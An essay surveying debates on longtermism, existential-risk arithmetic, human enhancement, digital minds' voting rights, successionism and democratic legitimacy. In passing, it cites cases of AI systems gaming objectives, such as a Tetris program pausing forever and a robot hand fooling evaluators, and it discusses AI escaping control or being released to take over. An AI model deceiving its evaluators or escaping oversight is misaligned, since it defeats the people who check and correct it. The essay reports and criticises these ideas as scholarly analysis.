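Bostrom's 2013 paper is also the best-known source for the claim that reducing existential risk matters more than almost anything else. The philosopher David Thorstad reconstructs the calculation in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). The calculation assumes a deliberately modest future in which a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the chance of losing this future by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, is then worth 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> (100 million) lives in expectation.

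Bostrom then allowed for digital minds running on computers across the regions of space that humanity's descendants might settle, using an estimate of 10<sup>54</sup> years of life. (Cremer and Kemp mistakenly give this as a number of people.) Even if that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he wrote, lowering existential risk by 10<sup>-18</sup> of a percentage point does as much good as saving 10<sup>20</sup> lives.

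Bostrom's figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. One per cent of 10<sup>54</sup> life-years is 10<sup>52</sup>, or 10<sup>50</sup> lives of a hundred years. Multiplying that by the 10<sup>-20</sup> reduction in risk gives 10<sup>30</sup> lives. The error does not change the conclusion, because both figures are vastly larger than the number of people alive.

Thorstad cites GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that rate, a billion dollars would save about 200,000 people. If the future holds 10<sup>16</sup> lives, a modest estimate, a billion dollars spent on existential risk does as much good by lowering the risk by one part in fifty billion, a change too small for any study to detect. A donor who accepts this calculation will therefore prefer almost any plausible-sounding work on existential risk to bed nets, however weak the evidence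 that the work succeeds.

Philosophers call this difficulty Pascal's mugging. A stranger who says he is a wizard promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if Pascal multiplies the prize by its probability, he should hand over the money. Longtermists usually reply that the danger from AI is far more probable than that. Cremer and Kemp object that this reply, even if correct, covers only AI and leaves open what to do about more speculative threats. The reply also makes the astronomical numbers less important, because a one in ten chance of AI killing everyone this century would be a reason to act even without the prospect of 10<sup>54</sup> years of digital life.

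### The techno-utopian approach

When Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp first published *Democratising Risk* in 2021, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at CSER, so they were criticising their own field. They describe the techno-utopian approach as a combination of three beliefs that support one another. Transhumanists hope that posthuman lives could be much better than ours. Total utilitarians hold that every happy life added to an outcome improves it, so the number of possible posthumans matters enormously. Strong longtermists see securing that future as an overriding duty. Cremer and Kemp accept that few authors hold every part of this view, but they find much of it in the field's best-known books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

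They argue that hardly anyone else thinks this way. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians must be fewer still. Among the 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a 2007 survey, 90 per cent were male and the median age was in the early thirties. Most existential-risk researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

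This evidence shows that the field is narrow, but it shows less about what the public believes, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge. Other surveys suggest that people's views on extinction change easily. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, cites one in which 23 per cent of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves some survivors. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they told people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Many people can evidently be persuaded to care about the far future, but their survey answers don't show that they accept strong longtermism.

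In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord tried to define existential catastrophe without assuming one vision of the future. He defined it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the whole set of futures open to humanity. He wanted people first to reduce existential risk to a very low level and then to begin a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with the future. Under this definition, a contented world without posthumans may have lost none of that potential, as long as its inhabitants can still change their minds.

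Cremer and Kemp reply that the Long Reflection comes too late, because Ord must already have some idea of humanity's potential to know which events threaten it. For example, he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, but they see no reason why someone who values virtue, freedom or equality above all must agree. He also warns of "desired dystopias", in which an ideology leads people to renounce further technological progress. Cremer and Kemp think such judgements do more harm under a neutral-sounding definition than under Bostrom's, because readers can see his transhumanism and reject it. They add that nobody has settled how much potential must be lost, or how probable the loss must be, before a danger counts as existential. Journalists often misreport Ord's one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century as a chance of extinction.

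The objection is strongest against claims about stagnation and the collapse of civilisation. It has little force against claims about extinction, which would rule out every future anyone might hope for, and Cremer and Kemp themselves grant that most people would want to avoid it. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* argues, without estimating future populations, that people have a chance to solve their other problems as long as civilisation continues.

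Ord also offers reasons that don't depend on the number of future lives. Some people feel bound to the thousands of generations before them and do not want theirs to be the last. Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons support preventing extinction but not strong longtermism. They are right, and this helps Ord as much as them, because it means a person can work to prevent extinction without accepting the techno-utopian approach.

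### When the response does the damage

Cremer and Kemp's most practical worry is that efforts to reduce existential risk could increase it. If permanent stagnation is a catastrophe, permanently giving up a dangerous technology may be one too. They quote Bostrom's admission that, under his definition of existential risk, without technology "our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil".

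They think this helps explain why the field preferred managing dangerous technologies to stopping them. Ord ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century, yet he recommended research on making advanced AI safe over delaying or halting its development. Others proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing risky ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that governments could time dozens of linked inventions so precisely, and ask why a ban would be harder. They point to a 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on it.

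Some critics also fear what governments might do in the name of survival. The prospect of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and these critics think Bostrom's later discussion of worldwide surveillance invites similar measures.

Their account of the field's attitude to technology is out of date. MIRI now calls for a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI, and signatories of the 2023 pause letter asked for a moratorium of the kind they said researchers neglected. Bostrom's definition also doesn't commit anyone to haste, since only a permanent loss of potential counts. According to his summary of *Astronomical Waste*, even a very long delay can in theory be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

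Cremer and Kemp recommend splitting the subject between philosophers, who would study whether extinction is bad and what kinds of society are worth having, and other researchers, who would estimate the chances of global catastrophe and extinction. An epidemiologist could then estimate the probability of a deadly pandemic without first agreeing with a philosopher about posthumans. They also recommend that authors state their moral assumptions. Risk researchers would study how exposed and vulnerable societies are as well as the hazards themselves, as climate scientists do, and ordinary citizens would deliberate about which risks to accept.

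The separation should work well for extinction, which a scientist can define without a theory of value. They concede that it can't be complete, because somebody still has to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. They would give that decision to a wide public, because they think diverse groups tend to make fewer mistakes than small groups of experts.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

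Shulman and Thornley accept one of the main complaints about longtermism. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. They might build underground colonies whose residents never leave, or cut Social Security and medical care to pay for further precautions. Voters would vote out any government that tried this, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that democracies cannot base their policy on the argument.

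Ord argues that longtermists need not go so far, because a person can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still think there are limits to the sacrifices a government may force on anyone. That seems philosophically right, but as Thornley has pointed out, an official still needs to know how much risk reduction a billion dollars should buy, and she cannot work that out from a general concern for future people.

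Shulman and Thornley start from the figures that American agencies use to decide whether to make roads safer. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates of the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they calculate that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such an event in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

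They consider a package of measures, including vaccine development, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even without counting future generations.

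AI safety would account for at most about $10 billion of the cost. With Shulman and Thornley's values, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by roughly one in 65,000.

The assumed reduction in risk is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points only as a low bar. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the package would avert disaster in at least one. A person who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy won't agree, at least about AI. But researchers can collect evidence on that dispute, because it concerns how machines behave. Shulman and Thornley cite a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing and a simulated robot hand that fooled human evaluators into thinking it had completed its task. These cases are far from catastrophic, but they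 show that developers can fail to specify what they want.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary analysis would get longtermists most of what they want. Governments now spend so little on these dangers that the best measures for saving people alive today are often also the best for preventing extinction. Each further measure then reduces the risk by less. If safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak and better monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, whichever is introduced second removes only half as much risk as it would have alone.

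### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants longtermists their ethics but questions their numbers. Bostrom arrived at 100 million lives by multiplying the future population by a change in cumulative existential risk over ten million centuries. But people alive now mostly affect the risk in their own century. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century must fall to about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, around a hundred thousand times higher.

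Suppose the risk stays at 20 per cent in every century. The chance of surviving ten more centuries is then about 11 per cent, and a hundred more, about one in five billion. If *r* is the risk per century, humanity can expect to last another (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, or four in this case. With a billion lives in each century, the expected number of future lives falls from 10<sup>16</sup> to four billion. Bostrom's reduction of one millionth of a percentage point, applied to this century alone, then saves about 50 lives in expectation instead of 100 million.

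On Thorstad's model, reducing risk is less valuable if the world is extremely dangerous, because if one danger doesn't kill everyone, another soon will. People who think the world is that dangerous usually conclude that reducing risk is extremely valuable. An earlier analysis estimated that a $250 billion programme against biological threats could cost as little as 12.5 cents per year of life saved. With a background risk of 20 per cent, the estimate rises to $50, and if the programme lowers risk only in this century, it rises to $250. Good global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

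Thorstad also doubts that there will be so many people to save. Longtermists tend to estimate how many people a planet could support, while demographers ask how many children people will choose to have. According to one projection, if fertility settles at around 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without any catastrophe.

The main answer is that risk may not stay high, and if humanity survives a few dangerous centuries and then becomes safe, its expected future is enormous again. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a 10 per cent chance that near-total safety is possible and another 10 per cent chance that people who escape one disaster would live to reach it. Together these divide the value of reducing risk by a hundred, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup>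 people. The post argues that falling birth rates matter little for the same reason, since even a 1 per cent chance that people will fill the available space leaves a vast expected population.

This is a good reply to the constant-risk model, and Thorstad's paper mostly sets aside the possibility of lasting safety. But as a commenter on the post observed, the reply also assumes that some technology could reduce nearly every other danger to zero. The post's candidate is very advanced AI, so readers who doubt that anyone will build it have less reason to accept the reply. The post also argues that any chance of infinitely many happy minds makes the expected value infinite, which brings back the problem of Pascal's wizard. The safest conclusion is that the value of the far future could be enormous or quite ordinary, depending on forecasts that nobody can check.

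### What depends on longtermism

Much of AI safety does not depend on those forecasts. If there is a small but real chance that an AI will kill large numbers of people in the next few decades, developers have reason to test systems before release, and governments have reason to fund research on controlling them. Someone who gives no weight to unborn generations can accept this reasoning.

People who agree on what counts as an existential catastrophe can still disagree about how long to delay advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400. On these assumptions, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97 per cent, because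 even a 3 per cent chance of another 1,400 years averages 42 years. Bostrom also models cases in which safety research makes waiting worthwhile, but the best delay is usually no more than a few years unless the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the accelerationism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent. Bostrom said in a LessWrong discussion of the paper that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered and wanted only to see what followed from it. The result is a problem for critics who expect AI policy to become more cautious once people stop thinking about the far future, because a living person may gain centuries from superintelligence and lose only decades if it goes wrong. A very long wait is much easier to justify if future generations count, since they lose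 little by the delay and everything by extinction. Yudkowsky considers death from superintelligence nearly certain, so his call for a ban makes sense even for people who care only about themselves.

Longtermism makes a clearer difference when money is short. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5 per cent, but the chance that such a war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only about 0.1 per cent. A government that wants to save its citizens' lives should therefore take nuclear war very seriously, while a strong longtermist would move some of the money for preventing it to AI and pandemics. Similarly, refuges that would let a few survivors restart civilisation would save hardly anyone now alive, so Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American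 would give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

A longtermist might be delighted by a billion years of healthy, peaceful human life. She would consider that future a catastrophe only if she also believed that posthuman lives would be far better, or that a good future must contain as many happy beings as possible.

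## Enhanced humans, digital minds and equal citizenship

If some people became posthuman, they would share a world with others who did not. Bostrom's assurances of free choice and wide access cover how people would become posthuman, but not how the two groups would live together afterwards. Opponents of transhumanism have long doubted that citizens with vastly different abilities could keep equal rights.

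### Fukuyama's argument

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002), in *Our Posthuman Future*, based equal rights on the fact that people are not very different from one another. He cited Thomas Jefferson's remark that nature had not put saddles on some people's backs and boots and spurs on others. In 1776 Americans denied women and black people political rights because they did not think them fully human. In Fukuyama's account, these groups gained rights as people discovered that this belief was wrong. He argued that genetic enhancement could create real differences of the kind those Americans had imagined. Rich parents would buy it first and pass the advantages on to their children, and humanity might eventually divide into distinct types.

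In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight writers to name the world's most dangerous idea. Fukuyama (2004) chose transhumanism and suggested that equality might be its first victim.

1. People have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence.
2. Enhancement would change that essence in some people.
3. Enhancement therefore threatens equal rights.

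In *Transhumanism*, a reply that reused Fukuyama's title, Bostrom (2004) tested the first premise by imagining a visitor from outer space. If she were conscious and capable of acting morally, lacking a human essence would be no reason to deny her rights. Fukuyama could define the essence more broadly, as the capacity for moral agency, so that the visitor has it too. But a longer life or a better memory would not take that capacity away, so the second premise would fail. If he defined the essence more narrowly, as an unaltered genome for example, the second premise could hold, but then it is hard to see why anyone's rights should depend on it.

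Fukuyama's argument does not explain what justifies equal rights, but it is more convincing as a prediction about politics. The riders in Jefferson's metaphor could rule others without a philosophical justification, as long as they had the power to do so.

Bostrom (2005) answered in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that laws and institutions already stop strong groups from enslaving weak ones. For example, he noted that the tallest 90 per cent of people could unite against the shortest tenth but don't. He expected a continuum of people with different enhancements, which would leave no obvious division between opposing sides. He also pointed out that when Western societies extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, nobody else had to lose theirs.

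Height is a poor comparison, though, because being tall doesn't help people run courts and armies, whereas being much cleverer and living much longer might well. Institutions protect the weak only while those in charge want them to. Bostrom recognised the extreme case of a superintelligent machine. He thought anyone planning to launch one should first have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than the alternative.

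Fukuyama also worried about longer lives for a reason that doesn't depend on a human essence. He thought most people settle their view of the world by about thirty, so political change often has to wait until one generation dies and another takes over. If people routinely lived to 150 or 200, change would slow down even though everyone still had one vote, and the young would compete for jobs with their great-great-grandparents. Transhumanists usually answer complaints about inequality by promising wide access, but wide access to life extension would make this problem worse.

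### Moral status as a threshold

Philosophers use "moral status" to mean how much a being matters for its own sake and what others owe it as a result. Most people think a rat has some moral status and a person has much more. If status keeps rising with ability, posthumans might matter more than people and could have a principled claim to superior rights.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan favours the view that any being that can understand reasons and answer for what it does is a person, and that all persons have the same moral status, however great their abilities. On this view, a posthuman wiser and kinder than anyone alive would deserve more admiration but no more rights. Democracies already treat adult citizens roughly this way, giving each one vote regardless of how much they know about politics.

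Other philosophers doubt the threshold. Buchanan has to explain why losing some of the relevant ability can end a being's personhood, while gaining any amount more makes no difference. People also rank animals above rocks and persons above animals, and a ranking that stops at our own level is suspect because it favors us. These are fair challenges to Buchanan's moral theory, but a democracy doesn't need the theory. Citizens have good reason not to let officials grade them by worth, even if some people are worth more, because the officials would probably abuse the power.

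In *Citizen Cyborg*, James Hughes (2004) proposed a similar political programme, called democratic transhumanism. He meant it as a third way between Fukuyama's camp and people who want enhancement without limits. He argued that the new technologies could make life better for everyone if they were under democratic control. He would also base rights on being a person, human or not.

The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Book Review Citizen Cyborg by James Hughes* (2005) grants that Hughes does not want oppression but warns that his theory invites it. If rights depend on a mental capacity such as self-awareness, some humans will not qualify, and whoever has power will decide which ones. A newborn would fail many such tests. Hughes can meet the objection by granting rights on the basis of either personhood or membership of the human species. Posthumans and intelligent machines could then gain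 rights without any human losing them, though he would have to give up the idea that species is irrelevant.

In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Thomas (2024) distinguishes Hughes's techno-progressive wing of transhumanism from a libertarian one, often associated with Silicon Valley, which stresses each individual's right to upgrade. Thomas objects that the word "enhancement" implies a ranking of better and worse human beings, and that transhumanists give too little attention to the economy in which companies would sell the technology. A public health service could offer a memory treatment to everyone, while a private market would offer it first to people who were already advantaged. Fukuyama's prediction is much more plausible if the treatment is sold privately.

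### Designed children and the duty to enhance

Fukuyama feared for people without enhancements, while the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried more about children with them. Pugh (2014), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, finds two arguments in Habermas's work. Suppose a couple choose genes for musical ability because they want a violinist. Their daughter may grow up feeling that her body carries their expectations. She can argue with a music teacher, but she could not object when her parents chose her genes.

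Habermas's other, more abstract argument is that a person can see herself as the author of her life only if something about her came before other people's plans. Birth normally provides this, because nobody chose the genes she started with. A designed child would lack that starting point and might be unable to see herself as the equal of her designers.

Bostrom replied that a girl whose parents picked her genes has as much choice as one who got hers by chance, and perhaps more if she is healthier and more talented. He added that people in the 1970s had wrongly predicted severe psychological harm to test-tube babies. Pugh thinks liberals have dismissed Habermas too quickly, but finds a tension in his position. Habermas would allow parents to remove a terrible genetic disease because he thinks any child would consent, but this too replaces chance with a decision. Health is not a neutral standard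 either, since some deaf parents do not consider deafness an affliction.

Habermas's first argument gives parents a good reason for restraint, but it depends on how designed children would feel, which we can't check because there are none to ask. His second argument would rule out the therapies he wants to permit.

Susan Levin, a philosopher at Smith College, thinks the conflict with liberal democracy lies in how transhumanists argue. In an interview with Smith College (2021), she said that objections about safety and inequality are limited because research, regulation and subsidies might one day answer them. Her own objection, in *Playing to lose*, an essay for Oxford University Press, is that transhumanists rely on two incompatible arguments. They stress personal freedom when critics mention eugenics, but when they recommend enhancement they appeal to welfare and compare it to vaccination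 or water fluoridation, which governments often impose for everyone's good.

Levin's main example is Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which holds that parents are morally obliged to aim for the child who can expect the best life. Savulescu and Guy Kahane insist that the law should not enforce this duty. Levin doubts that they can hold this position, because a utilitarian values autonomy only as a means to well-being and will want legal coercion whenever it produces more well-being. According to Levin, Bostrom has favoured pressuring people through health insurance and schools to prepare society for legal mandates.

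Levin understates how hard it is to get from a moral claim to a legal one. Most people think it is wrong to break a promise to a friend, but hardly anyone wants the police involved. A utilitarian can also oppose coercion because governments so often misuse it, though that defence depends on the consequences and fails if the stakes are high enough. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have argued that humanity must enhance people's altruism and sense of justice to avoid extinction. Levin points out that such a programme could allow no exceptions, because one untreated person might cause the disaster. In this case the fear of extinction really would override an individual right, though the proposal concerns human biology rather than AI.

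### A million copies of one voter

Digital minds, such as conscious AIs or detailed emulations of human brains, would be harder to reconcile with equal citizenship than enhanced humans would. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) assume that such minds could be conscious and matter morally, and ask what would happen to ordinary political principles.

If a country with 600,000 human voters granted citizenship to one digital person, she could copy herself. If she and every copy kept doing so, there would be 1,048,576 of her after twenty rounds of doubling. Each would have the memories and abilities that earned the original her vote, so each would seem entitled to vote too. Together they would make up about 64 per cent of the electorate and could rewrite tax and property law. Under one person, one vote, whoever could afford the most computers could therefore take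 control of the country without cheating.

Buchanan's threshold does not help the humans here, because the copies do not claim a higher status. They win because they have equal status and outnumber the humans.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who makes copies of herself might have to share her vote with them. If she made a million copies, each would have about a millionth of a vote. That seems fair on the first day, when they all think alike. Ten years later they may have different jobs, friends and opinions, but each would still have almost no say in the laws she lives under.

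Denying digital minds the vote altogether would protect the humans, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They also consider limits on copying, such as quotas or a deposit large enough to support the new minds. They argue that governments would soon restrict human reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Limits on copying infringe the freedom to reproduce, but they seem the least bad of these options because they take no vote away from anyone who already exists and could apply equally to humans and machines.

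The same difficulty arises with money. A government might pay everyone a basic income after AI has taken most jobs. If digital minds multiply and receive equal shares, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead spends its budget where it does the most good, most of the money could go to digital minds, because they may be much cheaper to support. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year.

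They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used the term "utility monster" for a creature that gains more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require us to sacrifice ourselves to such a creature.

Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries for reasons other than low living costs. A mind on fast hardware might experience thousands of years of life in one calendar year. Digital minds might also feel more intense pleasure than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within moments in a fire, while no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineer could build a mind without that imbalance.

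*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies a confusion in this account. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first route they describe is rapid reproduction, which strengthens a group's claims without making any member unusual. The distinction is important because large numbers of ordinary minds would be enough to create the voting problem, even if all the stranger claims about superhuman bliss were false.

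Shulman and Bostrom say that simple utilitarianism implies we should hand everything to the super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful", but they do not recommend this. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. A total utilitarian should find the third about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom think the third may also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because a digital economy could be so rich that a ten-thousandth of it would far exceed the world's present wealth. They favour this kind of compromise partly because they are unsure which moral theory is right.

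The humans in this future would be rich, but their safety would depend on the digital majority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. This raises a stronger form of Habermas's problem, because the designers would choose the voters' political preferences before the voters existed. Shulman and Bostrom reply that whoever builds a mind has to give it some preferences, because there is no natural default. But an election gives a government much less legitimacy if an earlier government designed most of the voters to support it. Shulman and Bostrom do not claim to have solved this, and call for more work on arrangements that would be both morally acceptable and practical.

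### Successionism

Successionists go further and hold that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Several prominent technologists have expressed similar views. Rich Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, said that human extinction would be OK if people were really holding the universe back, and said on another occasion that "we should not resist succession". Larry Page, the former chief executive of Google, reportedly told Elon Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step. Guillaume Verdon, who promotes rapid AI development under the name Beff Jezos, considers attachment to the human form counterproductive if the aim is more intelligence in the universe.

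Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, collected these statements in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He calls Sutton, Page and Verdon accelerationists because they value intelligence or evolutionary fitness. But he thinks utilitarians at AI companies are more dangerous. If well-being is all that matters, and AIs could have far more of it than humans, then a universe full of blissful machines would be better than one with people in it. He thinks this view is more common among the industry's leaders than the accelerationist one, and more persuasive because it sounds kind.

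Hendrycks notes that the Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the risk to intelligent life originating on Earth, from "hx-risk", the risk to humans. If humanity died out and happy AIs inherited the cosmos, that would be a disaster for humans but hardly one for intelligent life originating on Earth. He is right that the distinction follows from Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. But using the distinction does not show that someone thought human extinction unimportant, because a person who cares about both risks also needs a term for each.

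His evidence about particular people is weaker. He lists marriages and a shared house that link Anthropic's leaders to founders of effective altruism, but these ties don't show what any of them would do to humanity. He concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. He worries about a hard choice where protecting humans would mean giving up a vast amount of future well-being. For instance, voters might decide to limit AI's powers, and utilitarians who thought this a terrible waste might release an AI capable of taking control.

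Hendrycks does find people who sympathise with handing control to AI. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, has argued for giving control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI governance think tank Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. But Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy.

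Effective altruists discussed the essay in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. The person who started the thread thought the essay was well informed and wanted members to have an answer ready. One commenter objected that the movement is "almost obsessively" concerned about human extinction. Utilitarians can also have their own reasons to want humans to survive, since AIs may be incapable of well-being or may suffer. Another commenter complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because people dislike its conclusion, although slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. These replies came from ordinary forum users, not from the company staff Hendrycks names.

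The most useful reply was that even a successionist needs to solve the alignment problem. An AI that escapes its makers' control will pursue whatever goals it has, and there is little reason to expect those to include anyone's happiness. A utilitarian who understood this would not rush to build one. The reply is weaker if developers learn to control an AI's goals, because a utilitarian could then build the successor he hoped for. One person in the thread thought a flourishing, conscious superintelligence was well worth building, but said there must be a way to do it without wiping out humanity.

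Hendrycks suggests that once AI can do most AI research and companies depend less on scarce talent, the American government might block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats". If that meant excluding people from jobs because of their moral philosophy, it would violate the individual rights that liberals want to protect. A rule that nobody may hand power to an AI without public authority would address the danger without penalizing people for their beliefs.

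He also wants AI to follow common-sense morality and offers a theory called eigenism, in which each person cares about others according to how closely connected they are. A commenter replied that, by the figures in eigenism's founding paper, a family dog has about 75 per cent of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Hendrycks calls it "profoundly undemocratic" for a small group to guide AI by a philosophy most people reject, an objection that would also apply to a small group of eigenists.

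Critics who attribute successionism to AI safety as a whole are accusing many people of wanting what they are trying to prevent. Much of the existential-risk network was set up to prevent the outcome that successionists welcome. MIRI calls for a worldwide halt for this reason, and the 2023 pause letter asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them. Hendrycks himself works in AI safety. This opposition does not rule out a peaceful and gradual succession, which Bostrom's definition would permit and some longtermists might welcome.

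Hendrycks's only figures for how common the view is come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. Critch estimates that about 5 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter for survival, and about 10 per cent would be comfortable with it because they think AI will be morally superior. If the groups don't overlap, the total is about 15 per cent.

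These are one man's estimates, not survey results, and they cover the AI profession in general, with no separate figure for safety researchers or the people who run AI companies. Public statements are also a poor guide, because employees have reason to keep quiet. Michael Druggan announced that he no longer worked at Musk's company xAI because of posts about his philosophy of AI. Other successionists may have kept quiet to avoid the same outcome, so the view could be more common than it looks, but people who have never held it would be silent too. An anonymous survey would be better evidence if it had separate questions about violent extinction, voluntary replacement and sharing the world with digital minds, since a person could easily accept the last and be horrified by the first.

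## Emergency powers, future people and democratic consent

Enhanced humans and digital minds do not exist yet, but governments already have to decide what to do about existential risk. Critics argue that these decisions could weaken democracy in three ways. Officials might make citizens serve a vision of the future that many of them reject. They might take emergency powers and never give them back. They might also overrule voters for the sake of people who do not yet exist.

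### Reasons every citizen could accept

The philosopher John Rawls thought that people in a free society will always disagree about religion, morality and the good life, even when they all reason well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains the ideal he and others built on this idea, that a state may impose rules on people only if it can give them reasons they could reasonably accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. Not everyone has to agree with the reasons, but it isn't enough for them to be true. Even if a legislator is right that God wants people to rest on Sundays, she must give an atheist shopkeeper some other reason for making him close.

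Many reasonable people do not care whether humanity becomes posthuman or fills the galaxy with happy minds. If a government banned a line of research to protect that future, it would coerce those people for the sake of someone else's ideal.

Rawls applied this standard only to basic rights, the structure of government and the distribution of important resources. He thought legislators could vote on other questions according to their deepest convictions. A parliament of longtermists could therefore fund a small AI safety institute because of their convictions, just as a parliament of music lovers could fund an opera house. It could not put cameras in every home on the basis of those convictions alone. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can draw this line, because nearly everything a government does affects somebody's rights or income. Others would extend the standard to all uses of political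 power, so even the institute would need a public justification.

Preventing extinction is easy to justify to people of any religion or philosophy, since they can't practise it if they are dead. *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, by Porter and Gibbons, uses Rawls's terms to define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys people's ability to develop and use a sense of justice and a conception of the good. This definition covers a worldwide tyranny with no prospect of recovery, but not a contented world without posthumans.

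A government can have a good reason to prevent extinction and still not know how much to spend on it. Shulman and Thornley favour cost-benefit analysis partly because it depends on what citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. This method is much easier to justify to a sceptical taxpayer than a calculation about 10<sup>54</sup> years of digital life. American presidents since Ronald Reagan have required agencies to use it to analyse major regulations. Some people object to putting a price on lives, as they also do with road safety rules.

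Longtermists who admit they may be wrong about ethics also have their own reason to seek public justification. Barrett and Schmidt argue that moral uncertainty can't support an absolute rule against policies that some reasonable people reject, but does count in favour of institutions that try to avoid such policies.

Porter and Gibbons also argue that existential risk gives people a reason to doubt democracy itself. Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society or their generation, and he thought they would insist on one vote each. Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would also want earlier generations to have avoided extinction, and nobody knows whether democracies are best at avoiding it. Most voters know little about policy, because learning about it takes time and one vote hardly ever matters. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer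 benefits that voters will notice soon. Porter and Gibbons conclude that people choosing under Rawls's conditions have some reason to permit experiments with undemocratic systems.

They do not claim that any other system would do better, and they accept that other considerations, such as the self-respect citizens gain from an equal vote, might outweigh this one. They also recognise that nobody can compare how well different constitutions prevent extinction, because no one would be left to record a failure. Experiments could test only more general abilities, such as planning ahead. An experiment with autocracy is also riskier than one with a new tax, because the autocrat may refuse to end it.

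### The vulnerable world

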